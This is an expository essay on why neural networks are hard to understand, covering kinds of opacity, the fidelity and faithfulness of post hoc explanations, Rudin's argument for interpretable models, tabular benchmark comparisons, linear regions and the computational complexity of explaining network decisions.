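# Inscrutable neural networks and the limits of post hoc explanation

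## What does it mean to say that a network is inscrutable and its explanation only an approximation?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into an answer through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Hospitals use networks to read X-ray images, lenders use machine learning to decide on loans, and chatbots run on very large networks. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside a network. A developer can print out every one of them, but Beisbart notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even computer scientists struggle to understand why these systems produce certain outputs for a given input.

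Researchers in explainable AI try to close this gap, often by building an explanation after the network is finished. A common complaint is that networks are made inscrutable and that the explanations are only approximations. "Inscrutable" here means that every part of the network can be inspected, but no person could understand the network in any reasonable time. That sounds close to a contradiction, so it helps to begin with networks that are both open to inspection and easy to understand.

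### Two networks small enough to follow

A network is built from units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total, z, through a simple function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). The most common function is probably the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), so a positive total stays the same and a negative one becomes 0. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard) compares ReLU to a simple tax system in which no tax is due below a threshold and the amount rises steadily above it. Units between the inputs and the output are called hidden units, but they can be inspected.

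Take two yes/no inputs, x1 and x2, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first network is a single unit with both weights at 1 and a bias of −1:

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The second network has two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and subtracts one from the other:

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

There are only four possible inputs, so a small table holds everything that either network can ever do.

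| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 = first network's output | h1 − h2 = second network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first network computes logical AND, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The second computes OR, since it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The second is easy to explain because h1 counts the inputs that are 1, and h2 subtracts one when both are. Jurafsky and Martin use the same hidden units with output weights of 1 and −2 instead of 1 and −1. The last row then gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the network outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1, which is XOR. Changing one weight turns OR into XOR, and anyone with the table can explain why.

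In practice, an algorithm finds such weights from examples, though textbook authors pick them by hand. Suppose the second network starts with the right hidden units but with a weight v = 0 on h2, so that its output is h1 + v × h2. On the input (1, 1) it outputs 2, but the right answer is 1. The squared error is (1 + v)², and its slope at v = 0 is 2. Training moves v a small step against the slope. If each step is a quarter of the slope, v goes to −0.5, then to −0.75, and so on towards −1. The other three inputs don't change v, because h2 is 0 for all of them. With XOR examples, the same procedure moves v towards −2.

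A real network differs from this mainly in that training adjusts all the weights at once, over a great many examples. According to Søgaard, older models such as spam filters had hundreds or thousands of weights and other adjustable numbers, while current language and vision models have millions or billions. The rule for adjusting them can be the same kind as the one above. It depends only on the error, not on whether a person could understand the result.

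### What makes a system opaque

People call a system opaque, or a black box, for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three. The first is secrecy, when a company or state keeps the workings to itself. The second is a lack of technical training, since even ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is opaque to someone who has never seen the notation. The third is a mismatch between large-scale computation over very many variables at once and the way people reason. Disclosure removes the first kind of opacity and teaching removes the second, but neither does much about the third, which is the kind that matters for inscrutability.

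The kinds of opacity are easy to confuse because one system can have several. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a trade secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two kinds of black box, a function that is proprietary and one that is "too complicated for any human to comprehend", and puts deep networks in the second group. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) divides opacity more finely, listing eight sources under architectural, analytical and socio-technical headings, and notes that the best remedy depends on the source.

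Søgaard also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in either way, by pointing to a patch on the scan or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms. A network with two weights may be easy to follow and still be training-opaque, because the finished weights don't record the order in which the examples arrived. The explanations discussed here are mostly about inference.

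Philosophers had a general term for this, epistemic opacity, before deep learning became common. In a 2009 discussion of computer simulations, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Boge and Paul Grünke later added a fundamental level, at which nobody could know them all. By Humphreys's definition, the OR network is opaque to a person only until he or she has worked through the table, which takes about a minute.

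The problem with the definition is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues this through a dilemma about simulations that also applies to networks. If the elements are large (picture in, label out), they are clearly relevant, but there are so few that everybody knows them and nothing is opaque. If the elements are single multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to repair the definition by asking whether a person could check every step of the process by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow as well, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

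The OR network shows why the extra clause about understanding is needed, since somebody could verify every sum in the table and still miss the idea that h1 counts and h2 corrects. In a later chapter, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026), Beisbart concludes that Humphreys's notion fits some forms of machine learning but covers only part of what troubles people about them. Another part is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models, such as "count the yeses, then take one off if there are two" for the OR network. Most accounts trace opacity to the observer's limitations, but Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some instances do not arise from those limitations at all.

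### What an explanation has to match

One way to avoid opacity is to use an interpretable model, which is simple or constrained enough that people can follow its own computation. Examples are a short list of rules and the two networks above. Such a model needs no separate explanation, and Rudin wants such models used for all high-stakes decisions. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. It is often a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. Another popular form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output.

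Explanations can also be global, describing a model's behaviour on all inputs, or local, describing one decision. When a US lender turns down an application, the law requires a local explanation, in the form of a notice giving the principal reasons for that refusal. Local explanations do not simply combine into a global one. In the OR network at the input (1, 0), changing x1 would change the output and changing x2 would not, so it is fair to say that x1 made the difference. At (0, 1), the fair answer is x2. Both answers are correct for their own inputs, but neither is a general rule. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, as fitting a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one in the region around a single input.

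How good is such an imitation? The easiest thing to measure is fidelity, meaning how often the explanation or surrogate gives the same outputs as the model. The rule "output 1 whenever x1 is 1" agrees with the OR network on three of the four inputs, so its fidelity is 75%. (It also has a fidelity of 75% to the AND network, which ought to make one a little suspicious of the measure.)

Faithfulness is stricter than fidelity. It concerns how well an explanation describes the computation the model performs, and an explanation can have perfect fidelity without being faithful. For example, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) matches the OR network on all four inputs, because it starts from 1 and subtracts 1 only when both inputs are 0. But it is a false account of what the OR network does, because that network has no unit that responds when both inputs are 0.

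Rudin gives a higher-stakes example, models that predict rearrest. Most of these use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. But race is correlated with both in the data, so a surrogate could predict such a model's outputs fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model explicitly used race. Rudin thinks that something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history.

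The literature does not consistently distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats them as synonyms. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity as the match with the model's predictions, and the measures it lists for assessing fidelity include two with "faithfulness" in their names. *FACE* (2025) calls an explanation faithful if the features it highlights are the ones the model uses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead requires that the explanation help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

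These differences affect results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour for a particular input, and prove that three established tests of it can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of those tests can give opposite results on the small networks. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the explanation is "because of x1". The sufficiency test keeps x1, deletes everything else, and checks whether the output stays the same. The comprehensiveness test deletes x1 and checks whether the output falls. If deletion means setting an input to 0, the explanation for the OR network fully passes the sufficiency test and completely fails the comprehensiveness test, because either input is enough without the other. The AND network needs both inputs, so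 its results are reversed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves the choice of test open, and that it has to be settled by the purpose of the explanation.

Fidelity and faithfulness are both independent of whether the model is right about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict quantities. Some surrogates imitated their network closely but still predicted the real data worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. These surrogates had missed the very part of the network's behaviour that made the network useful.

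### Two ambiguities in the complaint

The complaint that networks are made inscrutable and that their explanations are only approximations contains at least four claims.

"Made inscrutable" may describe a by-product of training or a deliberate design. Training reduces error, and if the weights that do this best happen to be unreadable, it will produce unreadable weights even though nobody wanted them. The inscrutability is designed if somebody prefers a model that outsiders cannot follow. That motive is plausible because, as Rudin points out, companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits to a simple model that anyone can copy. Secrecy alone would protect them just as well, though. In between, some developers choose a very large network for its accuracy, knowing and accepting that no one will be able to read it. Supporting the by-product claim requires studying what training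 does to weights. Examining weights cannot establish the design claim, because it is about people's intentions.

"Only approximations" is ambiguous too. Every summary omits things, and that is no objection to summaries. Søgaard's example is a one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, which has to drop most of the book, and a half-page summary has to drop more. But a summary can also contain a sentence that nothing in the book supports, which is a different kind of fault. The rule about race would be a fault of this kind, because it names a factor that the model does not use.

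Whether an explanation is incomplete or wrong depends on what someone takes it to claim. The statement "The network outputs 1 when at least one input is 1" is exactly true of the OR network's outputs, but as an account of the network's steps, it leaves out the counting and the correction. That omission doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the output, but someone about to change the weight on h2 from −1 to −2 needs to know those steps.

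## Must an accurate model be complicated?

If a model that people can follow predicts as well as a deep network, they can use it instead of trying to explain the network. Many researchers have assumed that such models are rare. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known statement of this assumption in his 2001 paper "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes its central claim: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." Breiman called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes/no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. His own invention, the random forest, predicts better by combining many trees, but he accepted that no doctor could interpret fifty trees at once.

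DARPA, the US military's research agency, later illustrated this belief in its call for proposals on explainable AI with a chart that showed accuracy falling as models became easier to explain. Rudin objected in 2018 that the chart's axes had no units and that it was not based on data. A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), included a similar chart but conceded that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate.

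### The evidence against a trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must sacrifice interpretability for accuracy, at least where the data have meaningful features. A feature is an input column, and it is meaningful if it is informative by itself, like age or the number of missed payments. On such data, she reports, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) or a short list of rules.

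Her best-known example is rearrest. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the best short rule list, and from records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this one:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
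4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use, has more than 130 factors. On the Broward County data, COMPAS and the rule list had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. The list is crude, but anyone can see its flaws. It predicts that a 20-year-old man with no record will be arrested and that a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences will not, and a defence lawyer could object to that in court.

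This comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it is an interpretable model that the company keeps secret. So the tie suggests that most of the 130 factors add little, but a network might still beat both. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, which compared standard machine learning methods with interpretable ones under several definitions of reoffending and found them about equally accurate.

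Rudin draws on her team's work predicting manhole fires and explosions on New York City's power grid. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable data from the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came after engineers read the simple models and noticed problems in the data, which the team then corrected. The most accurate final models were sparse, meaning they used few features. Ordinary benchmarks cannot measure this advantage of simple models because they keep the data fixed.

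Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had reported something similar in a 2001 comment on Breiman's paper. He said that models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same on test data, and that his scorecard did slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. Rudin thinks that Breiman had in mind linear models and the trees that his 1984 algorithm, CART, could find. CART builds a tree by rules of thumb and never checks whether a better tree of the same size exists, whereas current programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Rudin also counts generalised additive models as simple. These give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

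score = f1(age) + f2(prior offences) + …

In a linear model, each additional year of age has to change the predicted risk by the same amount. With a curve, the predicted risk can fall steeply in a person's twenties and then level off, and a reader can still check the curve on a sheet of paper.

In an additive model, one input cannot change the effect of another. The smallest function that such a model cannot represent for this reason is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) should both be higher than the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But each pair of scores adds up to the same total, f1(0) + f1(1) + f2(0) + f2(1), so this is impossible whatever the shapes of the curves f1 and f2. The usual remedy is to add terms for selected pairs of inputs, which a reader can inspect as contour maps.

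### Why there is often a simple model to find

Breiman's paper also contained the idea that Rudin now uses against him. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, developed it into an argument that simple and accurate models exist. (A later version has the title *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*.)

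The argument starts from a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class whose error is close to the lowest one:

error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

If the best model has an error of 30% and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error of up to 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in the class that belong to this set.

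Suppose that a complicated class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are near-best on future cases, and that a simple class consists of 526 of those models picked at random. Each pick has about a 99% chance of missing the near-best models, so the chance that all 526 miss is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or 0.5%. The simple class therefore almost certainly contains a near-best model, even though it was chosen without looking at the data. If the share of near-best models, called the Rashomon ratio, were 5%, a simple class of 104 models would be enough for about the same probability. If the ratio were 0.1%, the simple class would need 5,156 models.

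An analyst would then choose the simple model with the lowest error on the n training examples. If errors lie between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

training error of the best simple model ≤ lowest true error in the complicated class + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

Here γ is how far a model's error on future cases can exceed the best and still count as near-best. With 10,000 examples, a γ of one point and 99% confidence, the last term is about 1.5 points, so the simple model's training error is at most 2.5 points above the best that the complicated class could achieve. Because the simple class is small, fewer of its models could fit the training data by luck, so training error is a better guide to error on future cases.

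Real classes of simple models are not random samples, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. Their more general argument assumes instead that every good complicated model has a simple model within some distance δ, and that the errors of any two models differ by at most K times the distance between them. A near-best model then has a simple neighbour whose error is at most K × δ higher. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain many well-separated models, each has its own simple neighbour, so there are many simple models to choose from.

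The argument depends mostly on the assumption about neighbours, which becomes much harder to satisfy as the number of inputs grows. Semenova and colleagues list an approximation result for step functions, which are constant on each piece of a fixed grid. With N pieces and d inputs, the guaranteed error is proportional to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes twice as many pieces with one input but 1,024 times as many with ten.

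In these theorems, "simple" describes a smaller or less flexible class of models, so a class of 526 randomly chosen networks would qualify even if nobody could understand any of them. An analyst also cannot check directly which models are near-best on future cases. Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and searching for an interpretable model is worthwhile. That search can be computationally hard even when the model exists.

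In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Rudin and two co-authors attribute the large number of near-best models to noise, which here means that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. For example, the police may rearrest only one of two defendants with the same age and record.

Noise makes measured errors vary more from one sample to the next. On 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 1.4 points for a model that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 0.4 points for one that is wrong 2% of the time. Complicated models also fit the noise in their training data, so they do worse on new cases. The analyst responds by restricting the search to a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of that class is near-best. This fraction is called the Rashomon ratio. For ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, adding noise to the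 inputs provably raises the ratio. Rudin and colleagues mention the opposite case in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), where a complicated function generates the labels with no noise.

### Images, sound and language

Rudin classes computer vision and language as noise-free problems. A photograph of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. Very complex networks dominate these problems, but in her view they have made no comparable difference to noisy ones, because the Rashomon effect means that added complexity gains no accuracy.

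Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which is a noisy task because most sentences can continue in many ways, yet enormous networks are the best at it. The form of the inputs seems to matter at least as much. Each column in a table of loan applications means something by itself, but a single pixel in an image means almost nothing.

Even detecting an edge in a picture requires comparing pixels, because two neighbouring pixels form an edge only if one is dark and the other light. This is XOR again, so a model that adds up one curve per pixel cannot do it. A model with terms for pairs of pixels could, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which form over 11 billion pairs, and recognising a chair takes far more than one pair. Sound has the same problem, since a recording is a series of air-pressure readings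 that mean little one at a time. In language, the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

Engineers used to get around this by designing features by hand and giving the resulting table to an ordinary model. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found many such tables when they reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks for *TabArena*. They dropped at least 16 datasets for recognising handwritten digits or letters as "clearly outdated". They also left out other tables derived from images, text or audio, because specialised methods may have replaced tabular ones for those tasks. Rudin maintains that developers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, but those models are still deep networks that nobody could write out as four rules.

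### How large the gap is on tables

The claim that accurate models need not be complicated should hold for data in tables, but simple models have faced stronger competition there since 2018. Erickson and colleagues tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. The strongest interpretable one was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up the effects of single features and pairs of features. Its main rivals were neural networks and boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The newest networks, such as TabPFN, are pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given a table with some known outcomes, TabPFN predicts the missing ones without further training.

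The benchmark ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. In Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, as of 10 June 2026, TabPFN-3 was rated 1673, the boosted-tree program LightGBM 1433, EBM 1272 and linear models 962. EBM should therefore lose to TabPFN-3 on about ten datasets out of eleven, and to LightGBM on about seven out of ten. Pretrained networks are now strongest on small tables. On the 36 smaller datasets, TabPFN-3 was 253 points ahead of LightGBM. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) nevertheless describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

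An Elo rating doesn't reflect the size of a win, however, so one in the third decimal place counts as much as any other. The table below gives results for single datasets, which are more informative. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better and guessing gives 0.5. The last two rows instead give the typical size of the error, so lower is better. All models are tuned, and each entry combines several versions of the model.

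| Dataset | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (AUC) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Serious credit problems (AUC) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Accepting a coupon while driving (AUC) | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section (error) | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.074 |
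| Diamond prices (error) | 1144 | 612 | 519 | 510 |

On the two credit datasets and on diabetes, EBM is practically as accurate as the black boxes. Its error is 80% larger than the best network's on wing noise and 20% larger on diamond prices. This fits the argument about noise fairly well, since physical measurements follow their causes much more closely than a borrower's future does. The coupon data fit it badly, because EBM is 0.045 behind even though a driver's choice is surely noisy and the features have plain meanings. Perhaps the choice depends on combinations of three or more circumstances, which EBM's pair terms cannot express. Noise and meaningful features therefore do not guarantee that a simple model will be as accurate as a black box.

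Averaged over all 51 datasets, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than EBM's, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 30.6% lower than that of linear models. So linear models lose accuracy mostly because they are linear, and much less because they are readable. Tuning explains some of the rest. With default settings, EBM and LightGBM had almost the same rating in 2025 (1202 and 1206), though CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, reached 1432. Results from medicine are similar. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which combined models were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited.

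These figures may make EBM look better than it is, because an additive model is not always readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBM's contour maps are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or to check against what experts know. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six benchmarks it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms, so the gain in readability seems to reduce accuracy only a little.

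The benchmark may also be unfair to simple models, since it includes few besides EBM and linear models, and no optimised rule lists or small trees. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, complain that most comparisons concentrate on general-purpose algorithms, and they test 16 interpretable models. As Rudin argues against Breiman, a poor result for one algorithm does not prove that no good simple model exists.

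Another limitation is that TabArena tests models on randomly chosen rows, whereas a hospital might need predictions for patients unlike those in the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026) covers 142 datasets, including some in which the test cases come from later dates or from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Pretrained networks did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but boosted trees and ordinary networks beat them on larger tables and on new groups. The comparison included no additive models, so it is unclear how much less accurate they would be than the other models under those conditions.

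The trade-off between accuracy and readability is real for images, sound and language, and for tables whose outcomes follow closely from complicated combinations of the inputs. It is tiny or absent for many noisy decisions about people, including credit and probably rearrest, and these are often the decisions for which people most want an explanation. The coupon data show that developers cannot safely guess which kind of problem they have. Rudin accepts using black boxes to find out, since a developer can train one to see what accuracy is possible and then measure how far the best readable model falls short. For the home equity loans, the difference was 0.002.

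## How can a fully visible computation be impossible to follow?

Readable models cannot yet match deep networks on images, sound and language, so anyone who wants to understand those systems has to study the networks themselves. A network can be complicated in several ways, and some of them don't make it much harder to understand, although people usually blame complexity for the difficulty.

### Size

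The OR network has only two yes/no inputs, so a table with four rows covers everything it can do. Each extra input doubles the number of rows. With 30 inputs there are 1,073,741,824 rows, and someone reading one row per second without a break would need 34 years to finish.

A long table doesn't make a network inscrutable, though. Let s be the sum of all 30 inputs. The network

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

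outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and otherwise 0. It still has only two hidden units, and the sentence that explained four rows now explains a billion.

Most tables of this length have no such rule, since there are 2 to the power of 1,073,741,824 of them and far fewer short descriptions. A network of ordinary size can compute only a tiny minority of these tables. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits, about 3% of the table's length, so it is already a compressed version of the table. Compression doesn't make it readable, just as a zip file is no easier to read than the document inside it.

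The arithmetic is also too long to do by hand. If a network has a billion weights, a person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need more than 300 years to work out the output for a single input. Even then, they might not understand the idea behind the calculation. Size is therefore a problem mainly when no shorter, higher-level description exists, or when nobody can find one.

### Depth

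Depth, the number of layers between input and output, seems a more likely cause. Take a network with a single input x and draw its output as a graph. A ReLU unit changes slope only where its total passes zero, so each unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one bend, and 20 units give at most 21 straight pieces. The same 20 units can produce far more pieces in ten layers of two. Let each layer compute

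fold(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

and pass the result to the next layer. Between 0 and 0.5, this doubles x. Above 0.5 the second unit switches on and the slope becomes 2 − 4 = −2, so the output falls again and reaches 0 at x = 1. It is like folding a strip of paper in half and stretching it back to its old length. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both land on 0.6, and after a second fold 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 all land on 0.8. Each layer doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers give 1,024.

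*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) proved that deep networks can have many more linear pieces than shallow ones with the same number of hidden units. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) explained the difference by folding. The earlier layers fold different inputs onto the same point, so whatever the later layers do to that point applies to all of those inputs.

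The function has a one-line rule, even though its graph has 1,024 pieces: multiply x by 512, find the distance to the nearest whole number, and double it. For x = 0.3, the product is 153.6, which is 0.4 away from 154, so the output is 0.8. There are many pieces only because ten layers repeat one simple operation. Somebody who saw only the graph might give up on it, so the number of pieces is a poor measure of how hard a function is to understand.

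In practice, trained networks have far fewer pieces than the theoretical maximum, which is exponential in the number of neurons. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) counted the pieces along straight lines through the input space of networks that classify handwritten digits. Before training, when the weights were random, the count was close to the number of neurons. During training it fell slightly and then rose, but it stayed within a small multiple of its starting value, even though the networks reached 95 to 98% accuracy. Reaching the maximum takes very precise weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights of a sawtooth network much like the folding one, most of the teeth disappeared.

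Hanin and Rolnick explain that a neuron adds a bend only where its total crosses zero. To add many bends, the total must cross zero many times, which rarely happens with random weights and is apparently hard to learn through training. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they trained networks to memorise random labels, a task for which more pieces should help, but the number of pieces stayed close to its starting value.

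A line is a very small part of the input space, so results along a line don't show that these networks are simple. An image of a digit has 784 pixels. For almost any choice of weights, a single hidden layer of 64 units divides the space of all such inputs into 2^64 pieces, according to the formula in the second paper. That is about 18 billion billion, more than anyone could list, though most of those inputs look nothing like a digit. For deep networks, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports a bound on the average number of pieces that is also exponential as long as there are no more neurons than inputs.

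The network is a weighted sum of its inputs within each piece, so any single image has an exact and fairly simple formula. The formula stops being valid at the edge of the piece, and Hanin and Rolnick found that the typical distance to the nearest edge is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. In a large network, the formula therefore covers very little besides the image itself. Counting pieces also doesn't account for other possible difficulties, such as superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

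### How long it takes to answer a question about a network

A more direct approach is to ask how long a computer would need to answer people's questions about a model's decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) does this for models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output.

One of their questions is about the minimum change, the smallest number of inputs that someone has to flip to change the output. At the input (1, 1), the minimum change is two for the OR network, because turning off one input makes no difference, and one for the AND network. Another question is about the minimum sufficient reason, the smallest set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. At (1, 1), it contains one input for OR and two for AND. A rejected loan applicant would probably want to know the minimum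 change.

Both questions are easy for a perceptron, a single unit that outputs yes when its total reaches a threshold. For example, a lender might give 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for a clean payment record and 1 for an old bank account, and approve anyone with at least 7 points. An applicant with all four has 10 points. Removing the largest items first gives the minimum change. Without the job the score is 6, so one change is enough. Adding up the largest items until they reach the threshold gives the minimum sufficient reason. The job and the home total 7, so together they guarantee approval. Sorting the weights this way also works with a thousand inputs.

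This shortcut fails once there are hidden layers. For example, a network can check whether the guards in a museum can watch every corridor. The corridors join rooms, and a guard in a room can watch every corridor that leads out of it. Each input is 1 if a particular room has a guard and 0 if not. For each corridor, a copy of the OR network checks that there is a guard at one end or both, and a final AND unit outputs 1 if every corridor passes. With no guards the output is 0, so the minimum change is the smallest number of guards that can watch every corridor.

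Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover, and it is NP-complete. That means a proposed answer is easy to check, but a fast method for finding answers would also give fast methods for every other problem whose answers are easy to check. ("Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Most researchers believe no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved. Barceló and colleagues used vertex cover to prove that finding the minimum change is NP-complete for multilayer networks, even those with only a few layers.

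They also studied free binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes/no questions in which no path tests the same input twice. Decision trees are a special case. The table gives the results, with the harder classes under their technical names.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum change? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
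| What is the minimum sufficient reason? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a multilayer network, even checking a sufficient reason means ruling out every possible exception, which makes the problem coNP-complete. Finding the smallest reason requires a search as well as this checking, which puts it in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe to be harder than NP. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) later added the opposite of the minimum change, the largest change that leaves the output the same, as in "You would have been refused even if you had owned a home and had a steady job." This problem is also quick to solve for perceptrons and decision diagrams and NP-complete for multilayer networks.

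On the whole this supports the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees and linear models. It isn't a clean sweep, however. Finding the minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often treat as the model of readability, and exact counting is as hard for perceptrons as for networks. (For perceptrons there is at least a fast way to approximate the count.)

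### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast method finds the minimum change for every multilayer network, but a method might still work well on the networks that training produces. The proofs use networks built for the purpose, like the museum one, and nobody has shown whether a typical image classifier is as hard as those or easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the properties that make a model hard to interpret in practice.

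A bigger gap is that these theorems concern how hard it is to compute answers about a model, which can differ from how hard the model is for a person to understand. The museum network is easy to understand, since it checks that every corridor has a guard at one end, yet finding its minimum change is NP-complete. A decision diagram with ten million questions allows a fast search for the minimum change, but nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, which most authors define in terms of human understanding.

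The table implies that, if P ≠ NP, no program can quickly turn every multilayer network into an equivalent decision diagram, or flow chart. With such a program, the fast method for diagrams could also find minimum changes for networks quickly, and P would equal NP.

Most of the comparisons in the table depend only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. An exception is the comparison between diagrams and networks for finding a minimum sufficient reason. This problem is hard for both, so ranking one above the other requires the stronger assumption that NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ.

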